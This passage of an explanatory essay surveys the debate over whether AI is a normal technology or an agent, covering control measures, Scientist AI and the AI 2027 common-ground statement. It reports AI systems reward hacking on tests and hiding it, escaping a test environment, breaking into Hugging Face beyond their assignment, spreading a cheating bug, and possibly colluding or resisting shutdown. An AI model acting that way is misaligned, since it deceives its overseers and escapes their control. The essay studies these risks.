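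They also think that debates about control concentrate on two extremes, either training the model well and leaving safety decisions to it or having a person approve every action. They agree with Gwern that constant approval is uncompetitive, and they add that the person often ends up approving actions without properly checking them. Most of the useful methods fall between these extremes, and many come from cybersecurity and accident prevention.

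Suppose a firm lets an AI system pay its suppliers. The firm can restrict the system to an approved list of suppliers, following the security principle of "least privilege", under which nobody gets more access than the job needs. A circuit breaker can stop all payments once the daily total passes a limit. A simpler program can check each payment, hold it for a day so that staff can cancel it, and send unusual ones to an employee. Auditors can test these controls every quarter. None of this requires a breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying tasks for AI systems and overseeing that work.

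Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main control on AI, with regulation filling the gaps. They cite the self-driving car industry, where Waymo was cautious and leads on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also describe how the market failed with social media. Companies compete using recommendation algorithms that critics blame for many harms, and they have faced few consequences because researchers can't easily trace a harm to a particular algorithm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so their confidence in the market should extend only to failures that customers and regulators can see.

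### Misalignment as a speculative risk

In the best-known story of misaligned AI, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give such a system the chance to do this, because systems have to do well at unimportant jobs before anybody trusts them with important ones. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

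That reply works against a system that fails openly, but not against deceptive alignment, the danger Bostrom described in which a system behaves well only while it is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Defenders can use AI to detect deception, examine the system's internals, and protect banks, power grids and other targets so that no single failure is fatal.

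Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research can help to find out, not that misalignment is unlikely. They think it resembles the risk from YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a roughly 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet. Calling misalignment speculative in this sense is therefore a reason to keep researching it.

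They single out reinforcement learning toward one goal over a long period as notorious for misalignment. In a boat-racing game, an agent trained this way kept circling to hit the same targets because that scored more points than finishing the race. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real-world settings. A month later, however, they credited reinforcement learning for o3's skill with tools. o3 isn't necessarily the kind of system they had in mind, but it shows that developers can use the method to build something effective, so ineffectiveness is not a reliable safeguard.

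### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to agree on how dangerous AI is. They also reject the usual way of deciding under uncertainty, which is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, so that a 10 percent chance of a loss counts the same as a guaranteed loss a tenth of the size. Insurers can do this for car accidents because they have records of many similar accidents. AI catastrophe has no such record and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude.

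"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that governments cannot compromise between the two views, because some measures reduce one danger by increasing the other. One example is limiting powerful AI to a few companies, which the paper calls nonproliferation, after the policy for nuclear weapons. This might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and create a single point of failure, like Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when worms spread through the many computers running it.

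Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Many resilience measures, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for critical systems, would help no matter who is right about AI. Others, such as encouraging companies to release open models that anyone can download, would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

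They returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The writer Derek Thompson had accepted their argument about jobs but thought that AI's risks justified extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. They reply that "extraordinary" is a matter of degree. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. A measure that meets more of these criteria needs a stronger justification.

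Their practical objection is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes nuclear weapons somewhat controllable. Competitors can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open models and then on paid access to closed ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer software security as a better precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find flaws in programs at a scale no person could match. Defenders could use these tools too, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier shifts of this kind were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They also admit that the United States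 government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience takes. This weakens their case, because if the defences don't get built, the few months gained by restricting access may matter more than they allow, although they do accept that restrictions might help in the short run.

### Whether the thesis needs AI to lack goals

The economic half of the normal technology thesis doesn't depend on whether AI has goals. A hospital that adopts an AI scheduling system has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes, whether or not the system has goals.

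Most of the argument for control also holds if AI systems have goals. Firms already use approved lists, spending limits and audits on their employees, who certainly have goals. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for systems that deceive, but their argument requires safeguards that are stronger than whatever a system does to get around them. A fuse works because electric current doesn't look for another route. If an AI system does look for one, its skill relative to its overseers' becomes important, and how fast capability grows matters more than the thesis suggests.

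The line between capability and power also becomes less clear, because a model that is good at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody granted it. People can still decide how strong the barriers are, but the system's power also depends on how well it can get past them.

Another difficulty for the thesis is that AI may cause harm before it is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduced the thesis to the claim that a long chain of causes separates capability from its effects on society. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many points at which to intervene. But according to the labour researcher Enrique Fernández-Macías in Social Europe, the OpenAI agents that in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were still being trained or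 tested. The external controls that the thesis recommends might have stopped them, but only if they had been in place before any customer used the system.

Slow diffusion gives no protection against criminals, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their reply to Thompson, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same is true of a system acting outside its limits. Someone can therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about factories and law firms and still think that they underestimate how hard AI is to control.

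### Objections to the word "normal"

The education writer Audrey Watters objects to calling AI "normal technology". In her November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that the label places AI in a story in which technology always advances and always brings progress. People who believe this story conclude that they have to accept AI, but she wants them to see that they can refuse it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that scientists and engineers align themselves with the owners and government agencies that fund their work, rather than serving progress neutrally.

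Watters grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word "normal" to counter predictions of doom in which only technology has agency. They also reject the idea that technology determines its own path, and they advise businesses against rushing to adopt half-finished AI products. In their September 2025 guide, they write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they feared it wouldn't signal their disagreement with the superintelligence view.

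Her objection still has some force against their policy advice. They treat barriers to diffusion largely as problems for governments to reduce and want regulation that makes adoption easier. Their work offers a teacher who wants no AI in the classroom advice on how to adopt it carefully, but little on whether she may refuse it.

Other writers worry that the word "normal" makes AI sound too familiar. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who is sympathetic to the thesis but thinks the word implies AI will behave in the understandable ways of earlier technologies. A legal scholar reviewing for Jotwell is more favourable and suggests the phrase could become as popular as "surveillance capitalism", partly because people will misread it in constructive ways.

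### Language models as cultural and social technologies

Farrell, a political scientist, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for large social changes but say little specific about them. He gave his own account in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), written with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They compare language models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, and expect the models' effects to differ markedly from those of steam or electricity.

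Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use information that others have gathered. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, also reorganise that information so that many people can coordinate. A baker buying flour needn't know about the harvest, the price of diesel or a strike at the port, because the price of flour sums them up. The price is a "lossy" summary, meaning that nobody can recover the details from it.

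On this view, a language model is a lossy summary of an enormous body of human writing, and people can use it to do things they couldn't do with a library, such as turning ornate prose into plain language or a simple argument into metaphors. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

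Farrell and colleagues say that a chatbot gives the impression of talking to somebody because it is an invented character, like those people have always used to pass on information, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit. They argue that real agents perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise their own models of it, and "design novel goals". Culture depends on these abilities, because copying is useless unless somebody first comes up with something worth copying. They see no reason in principle why a machine could never have such abilities, but argue that language models are fundamentally different from real agents and that making them larger won't change this.

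This account raises questions that a debate about superintelligence would miss. Models are more accurate on what is common in their training text than on what is rare, so they might make culture more uniform. A summary can also favour whoever controls it. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) illustrates this with an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain.

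The view that a language model is a summary of human writing fits very well when the model is trained only to predict text. It also covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, since the ratings are human judgements too. It fits less well when an automatic check supplies the reward, for example by testing whether a program runs correctly. Training then reinforces whatever passes the check, even if no person ever wrote it. After AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, its play was no longer a summary of human games. A language model that gets a lot of training with automatic checks still starts from human writing, but calling it a summary of that writing leaves out what the later training added.

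Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see language models as self-motivated agents in the making. They note that the models are not optimizers, even though developers use optimizers to adjust their numbers during training. They are right that training a model with an optimizer doesn't necessarily make the model an optimizer. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, but grass has no plan to reproduce. Natural selection also produced foxes, though, which do pursue things, so knowing how a training process works doesn't settle whether it will produce something that pursues goals. Farrell and Shalizi's better evidence is a 2026 study in which Hägele and colleagues found that models tend to become incoherent as they go on reasoning. An incoherent system can't pursue a goal for long, whether the goal is its own or somebody else's.

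Even if AI resembles a bureaucracy, it could still behave in goal-directed ways. A government department can defend its budget for decades, even after everyone who originally worked there has left. In a 2010 essay that Farrell quotes, Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have "an implacable drive" to expand, though he thought "purpose" was too human a word for it.

### Agents that originate their own goals

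The argument about the word "agent" is older than language models, but it has become more heated as companies sell products under that name. The historian Yuval Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that agents plan, act on purpose, regulate their own conduct and reflect on it, and that machines currently can't. She thinks that calling AI a competitor takes agency away from people and hands it to machines, or really to those who design and control them, and that calling it a collaborator wrongly implies that people and machines have similar standing.

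Harari and Margaryan are partly arguing about different things. A multi-step agent makes decisions, and it could do so without reflecting on itself. Margaryan also gives no way to check whether a particular system has her four features. Her main recommendation, that AI should remain under human control and serve human purposes, would still make sense even if a system had all four.

In Social Europe, Fernández-Macías defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and proposes testing for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. By this standard, the products that companies call agents are sophisticated instruments, because people define the goal even if the products work out every step.

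Soldiers and employees also spend much of their time on goals that others have set. Fernández-Macías's definition doesn't deny them agency, because in his view agency depends on whether someone can refuse, whether or not they do. A person who follows a bad order has to overcome their own judgement, values or discomfort, which is why others hold them responsible for it. He argues that an AI system has nothing to overcome.

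That answer preserves the definition but weakens the test, because obedience looks the same from the outside whether or not the system had anything to overcome. An observer could conclude that it had nothing to overcome only by already knowing that it has no ends of its own, which is what the test was supposed to reveal. Refusal should be more informative, but Fernández-Macías attributes the refusals of some agents in the July 2026 incident to statistical variation. People are inconsistent too, and a soldier may refuse an order one day and obey it the next. A better test would give a system the same order many times, vary the reasons for and against it, and check whether the refusals change with the reasons.

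Such a test would also need a rule for deciding when values are a system's own. GPT-4o gave moral reasons for refusing Thorstad's imagined cancer research, but OpenAI had trained it to respond in acceptable ways. Soldiers also get their values from parents, schools and the army, yet people still regard a soldier's refusal as his own. Perhaps the difference is that people can examine what they learned and reject it. A model's refusals alone don't show whether it can do the same, a question closer to Margaryan's point about reflection.

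The definition matters much less for safety. Omohundro's chess robot got its goal from its designers, but it still had reason to disable its off switch. Fernández-Macías accepts that systems without agency can be extremely dangerous, and he describes the paperclip maximizer as an instrument that people can't handle safely. His definition matters more for blame. He worries that if people regard AI systems as agents, they will excuse the companies that build and run them. But the law already holds employers responsible for much of what their employees do at work, without denying that employees are agents.

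## The case that advanced AI is a new kind of agent

Writers who object to calling AI a tool seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Assembled from several of their texts, it has four premises:

1. Much valuable work requires pursuing an outcome across many steps.
2. Developers will therefore train AI systems to do it.
3. A system that does it well chooses subgoals that its designers did not choose.
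4. Safeguards that suit tools do not suit such a system.

If all four premises are true, advanced AI differs in kind from electricity, whatever its effect on the economy. A system could satisfy all four while working toward a goal that somebody gave it rather than one of its own.

### Present systems and future ones

Herd (2023), in *AGI isn't just a technology*, accepts that AGI is a technology, but only in the way that humans are technically animals. Calling humans animals is correct, but anyone who relied on that to predict how people think and behave would make serious mistakes. Herd regards harms from earlier technologies, such as boiler explosions and online misinformation, as accidents and side effects. He thinks building something more intelligent than people that actively tries to kill them would be far more dangerous.

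Herd's comparison shows that a true label can mislead, but it doesn't show that this one does. Biologists have learned a great deal about people by treating them as animals. His argument depends on whether AGI will have what he calls full agency, meaning that it pursues goals and chooses its own subgoals, and he says he would be far less worried if it won't. He was writing about future systems, and in his view no AI in 2023 had long-range goals and made new plans to achieve them.

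In *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that language models already take initiative, and they expect more of it as developers train models on harder problems. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. They suggest that once a system can plan its way out of confinement, it may be time to stop thinking of it as just a tool.

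Harari talks only about present AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he repeated that it is an agent and not just another tool. *When AI decides* (The News, 2026) quotes him comparing AI to a knife. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to kill someone, he said, but AI is a knife that can make this decision by itself. *When AI Becomes The New Immigrant* (Marr, 2026) reports that he also said AI can "learn and change by itself".

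This last claim is doubtful for ordinary language models, because the numbers inside the network normally stay fixed until developers train it again. Harari is right that a multi-step agent selects its actions and a knife doesn't, but this difference doesn't show that AI is a new kind of thing, since a chess program also selects its actions.

### Work that takes many steps

Herd agrees with Gwern that agents will displace tools, and offers as a further reason that subgoals help solve problems. One method, backward chaining, starts from the desired result and works out what has to happen just before it. Someone who wants to open a bakery in June needs to pass an inspection in May, so the oven has to arrive in April, which means the lease has to start now. Another method is to split a problem into parts and solve them separately. Herd thinks that people depend on these methods and that many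 kinds of AI would benefit from them too.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. They argue that this length has been growing exponentially and that longer tasks require more initiative. But some long tasks need little initiative. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, mentions that AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, far less time than a person would need. The old program already specified what the new one had to do, so the system had to plan the work but not choose its goal.

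Some very valuable work also doesn't involve pursuing an outcome. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins. *AI is not normal technology* reports that AlphaFold reached about 90 percent accuracy, where people had reached about 40 percent. The essay uses the example to show that AI can exceed human ability at more than fast calculation. The example also shows that a system can do so by answering a question and stopping. Turning a protein's shape into a drug still takes many more steps, but biologists can take them themselves.

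Drexler's proposal is a broader challenge, because it would divide even a long project among services that each do a limited job. For the bakery, one service could compare leases and another could plan the kitchen. Somebody would still have to notice that the oven was late and move the inspection. If the owner does this, no AI system is pursuing the outcome, but if she hands it over to AI, the coordinating system is a multi-step agent, even if every service under it is a tool. So valuable work often requires pursuing an outcome across many steps, but whether an AI system does this depends on what developers build and customers buy.

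### What developers are trying to build

AI developers have said openly that they intend to build agents. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a January 2025 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to agents, and Google announced one that could watch a user do a task once and then do similar tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

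Genewein and colleagues argue that developers would have a reason to make systems need less human feedback even without that excitement. Such feedback is slow and expensive, both in training a system and in supervising its work. But a system that gets less of it relies more on whatever objectives it has learned, which increases the risk that it will pursue them in ways nobody intended.

All this shows that companies want to build agents. It doesn't show that they have to, and some researchers have been designing an alternative.

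### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would understand the world without trying to change it. The system would combine a world model, which produces theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. If a chemist asked which of two experiments would reveal more about a catalyst, the system would calculate the answer and leave the chemist to run the experiment.

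According to the paper, Scientist AI could help researchers, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people work out how to build superintelligent systems more safely.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in more detail how to keep such a system from becoming an agent. They are concerned about "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified, and think it has two sources in today's models. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards the model for its effect on the people who rate it rather than for being right.

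The proposed solution to the imitation problem is to change how the system interprets text. Suppose a website says that a certain mushroom is safe to eat. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. The proposed system would instead record that a particular author made this claim on a particular date, and separately estimate whether the mushroom is safe, since the author might be careless or lying. Similarly, it would treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about what people write, and would have no reason to copy the robot.

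The core of the system, called the Predictor, answers a question *y* in a context *x* with a probability Q(*y* | *x*). Training tries to achieve

Q(*y* | *x*) ≈ P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*)

where P*ₙ* is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after starting from some initial beliefs and taking account of all *n* items in the training data.

The other part of the answer concerns what training may reward. If a system earns a higher score whenever a forecast comes true, training will favour forecasts that make themselves come true, like the one that killed the patient in Yudkowsky's example. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it compares the Predictor's answers only with a fixed set of data and never with what happens after somebody uses them. This rules out the kind of reinforcement learning developers use to make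 agents, which rewards a system for bringing about some future state of the world. The 2025 paper also suggests, as a precaution, asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where its answer affects nothing.

An ordinary program around the Predictor decides what to do with its answers. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of a serious failure at 0.1 percent without the patch and 1 percent with it. The odds of failure (the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure) rise about tenfold, from 1/999 to 1/99. The natural logarithm of the odds increases by about 2.3. If the developers have limited this increase to 1, the program blocks the patch.

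Bengio and colleagues also try to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They consider harms that no single wrong answer could cause. Suppose a disaster would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger on 20 particular questions, and it has a one-in-ten chance of making each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all 20 is one in 10²⁰. But a hidden goal could produce all 20 together, so the proof needs the assumption that training does nothing to favour such a pattern, which consequence-invariance is meant to ensure.

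The proposal has large gaps. It lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but doesn't include a finished algorithm. Its guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also doesn't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent, as Tallinn's master program would have done with a question-answering system in 2011. Indeed, the design puts any agency that a job needs into the surrounding program, where people can inspect it.

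Genewein and colleagues accept that intelligence and agency can be separated in theory. But they argue that a system that only answers questions is still a limited kind of agent, because its answers affect the world in which it will answer the next question. If its goal is to minimize its future prediction errors, it has a reason to steer users toward questions with predictable answers. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this, since it never rewards the system for doing well on later questions. Researchers can only check whether it works by training a Predictor this way.

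Even if Scientist AI works, Genewein and colleagues expect the most influential systems to combine high intelligence with full autonomy, because people will want to spend less time supervising them. The Scientist AI papers don't dispute this forecast. The 2025 paper says that the leading companies are increasingly focused on building general agents, and it proposes Scientist AI partly as a safeguard against agents that people build despite the risks. The proposal therefore challenges the idea that developers have to build agents, but it gives little reason to doubt that they will.

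### Subgoals that nobody chose

Herd's example of a dangerous subgoal is preventing people from interfering with a project. *AI is not normal technology* gives a milder example, in which a person asks for a coffee and the AI starts a coffee business to supply it. The goal of getting the coffee came from the person, but the system decided to open a business without being told to.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace such behaviour to the way developers make AI systems, which they say are "grown, not crafted". Engineers adjust a language model's network until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and may not know what else the network has learned. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of models that invent answers despite instructions to say "I don't know".

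That example shows that developers lack full control over their products, but not that the products are agents. A boiler with a faulty valve also does things its owner doesn't want. An invented answer may simply resemble the confident answers in the training text, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest.

A better example for their case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and a test checks whether it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The model could write a program that recognises this one list and prints the expected answer, but can't sort any other list. Anthropic reported that the model occasionally did this and sometimes altered the tests. Users reported that it hid the cheating in other files. The model's actions served an outcome, passing the test, that was not quite what anybody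 wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that existing training methods reward any cheating that a model can get away with. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view from recent incidents involving large groups of agents. Developers design automatic checks for the behaviour they expect, so the checks mostly miss behaviour the developers didn't expect. When the usual methods fail, agents that keep trying will sometimes find a solution that the checks miss.

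Chess programs already choose subgoals. One may try to trap a bishop, for example, without a programmer having specified that aim. People don't worry about this because every subgoal available to the program is a position on the board. A language model that can use the internet and write code has many more means available, some of which affect people. Whether its choice of subgoals is worrying therefore depends on the range of means it will consider and on how much weight it gives to other things people care about, which was Thorstad's point about robbing a bank. Asked for coffee, a system might consider opening a business and reject the idea as absurd.

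Researchers have paid particular attention to the subgoal of avoiding shutdown. Genewein and colleagues call it a technical problem with known solutions in theory, since researchers have worked out how to make an agent indifferent to interruption. They add that nobody has turned these results into practical guarantees for the most advanced models. The evidence from Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports the premise for small, local subgoals. It can't establish that capable systems will choose subgoals like resisting their owners, which would have to be tested by experiments on their goals.

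### Safeguards against a capable opponent

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the fullest defence of the claim that ordinary safeguards will fail. AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent.

AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everybody else. A good password will probably stop everybody else, but nothing will stop Mossad. An organisation facing such an opponent can't rely on computer security alone. The CIA presumably protects its computers well, but it still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies. AI Futures Project thinks that people facing a superintelligence will likewise have to make sure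 it doesn't want to harm them, which is the aim of alignment.

The group also questions the hope that AI will strengthen defenders as much as attackers. If both sides rely on misaligned systems, those systems might ignore their instructions and make a deal with each other.

It argues that the control methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as audits and monitoring, will be invaluable while AI is close to human level, because they would give people time to find better ones. It also grants that these methods might work indefinitely if AI never became very capable or agentic. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what kind of system the methods will have to control.

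The comparison with Mossad also leaves out some human advantages. Mossad has its own staff, money and territory, and its targets can't switch it off. An AI system starts out on computers that belong to its developer, who can cut off its network access, run thousands of tests on copies of it, and examine its internal calculations. The system would have to escape all this before it was in Mossad's position. But the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that a developer can have these advantages and fail to use them well enough.

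Some safeguards for agents may resemble institutions more than fuses. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, who set a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the conference organisers, and finally staged a boycott. The objectors had no way to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters, and Paglieri and colleagues concluded that such powers would have let them contain the cheating.

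This supports the premise that agents need different safeguards from tools, since tools don't need whistleblowers to watch them. But it also suggests that such safeguards are possible. They would depend on the objecting agents staying independent, and Genewein and colleagues warn that agents acting as referees could collude with the others or be persuaded by them.

### Replies on speed and human limits

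Much of the debate with Narayanan and Kapoor concerns how fast AI will change society rather than whether it is an agent. AI Futures Project argues that the two pay too much attention to cautious institutions. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI systems that predict sepsis, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any official process. A survey of legal professionals found that AI use rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. AI Futures Project attributes this fast adoption to AI's resemblance to a person. A lawyer already knows how to consult an assistant, so she can consult a chatbot without redesigning the office.

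Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated figures like these. One study found that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but estimated that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, because Amazon is important even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. It also thinks that the early adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use their own latest models immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay the automation of AI research.

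The two sides also disagree about whether human performance is near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people already predict political events nearly as well as possible, because so much depends on chance. AI Futures Project replies that each generation could have said the same. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the best forecasters. Later, researchers identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually good records, and then found better ways to combine many people's forecasts.

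*AI is not normal technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting, were about 20 percent behind superforecasters, and might match them by mid-2027. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully *outperform* trained people, and matching them wouldn't contradict that. The essay also cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most debates. The study doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which was about getting people to act against their own interests.

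Its criticism of how Narayanan and Kapoor compare people with AI is more effective. They say AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. The essay points out that this is almost true by definition, since a person can always copy the AI's answer, so every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. It says that in chess, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. To judge whether people can supervise AI, we need to know whether they still add anything to the answer.

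The essay's most concrete example of a catastrophe is a person using AI to design a dangerous pathogen, which the essay notes doesn't require AI to act autonomously. If that's right, the example is a reason to think AI is an unusually dangerous technology, but not that it is an agent. Evidence that AI will spread faster than electricity doesn't show that it is an agent either, because AI could be unusually dangerous and spread unusually fast while still doing only what people ask.

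Finally, AI Futures Project rejects the distinction between speculative risks and others. Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters also disagree about how likely that is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 percent and a quarter were above 40 percent. The reply also cites early March 2020, when some people thought the danger from Covid was too uncertain to act on. This is a good argument against ignoring uncertain dangers, but Narayanan and Kapoor had not recommended ignoring them. AI Futures Project concedes that it is interpreting them when it says they want policymakers to focus elsewhere.

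### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought together Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, and wrote the first draft of a joint statement, which the group published that November. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement.

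The two camps' most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, operate autonomously and coordinate with other systems at least as well as the best people. Before strong AGI, both expect AI to be a normal technology that mostly functions as a tool and can't operate autonomously for long periods. If somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, both agree that the result will not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

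Because autonomy is part of the definition, this is partly an agreement that a sufficiently capable agent is not a normal technology. But the agreement doesn't cover systems that could be autonomous enough to cause trouble long before they match the best people at everything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so outside the limits of their assignment, which is hard to reconcile with seeing them as tools. The AI 2027 team had allowed for something like this in a footnote, saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

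Kapoor and colleagues also all expect AI systems to match experts on most existing tests within a few years, yet none would be very surprised if an AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London and then report that the task was done.

On policy, they agree that:

- alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other defences;
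- current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making;
- developers should disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers;
- governments need more technical expertise, and should watch for any company that secretly uses AI to improve AI very quickly;
- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

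They still disagree about how soon strong AGI could arrive. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Their timelines differ because they disagree about how developers could build strong AGI. The AI 2027 authors think progress inside AI companies could be enough, especially once AI automates the research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop.

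The two camps also still disagree about safeguards. Both think control can work for weaker systems even if alignment is imperfect. For strong AGI, AI 2027 expects other controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so it treats solving alignment first as extremely important. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps but still trust the other controls more.

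## The view that models imitate agents without being one

The two camps at the 2025 workshop disagreed about when AI might stop being a tool. Other writers doubt that either "tool" or "agent" describes a language model. They regard it as a predictor that can produce the behaviour of many agents. On this view, when a chatbot seems to want something, the desire belongs to the character whose words the model is producing. Researchers call such a character a persona, and the helpful assistant that most people talk to is one.

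Farrell and colleagues also call the chatbot an invented character, but writers who hold this third view place more emphasis on who wrote the training text. People with plans wrote most of it, so a model that predicts it well has to reproduce some of their planning.

### Predicting the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the idea that people write because they have beliefs about the world and want to help bring something about. A language model receives only the text, but it can predict the next sentence better if it estimates who is writing. If a text claims that rutabagas are sentient, the best continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would think.

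Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles, each a list of ten statements. One kind of author believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles were not labeled by author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text, then examined the network's internal numbers at the fifth statement of each article. From those numbers, a simple formula identified the kind of author 98 percent of the time. When he set the numbers to their average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89 percent of the time.

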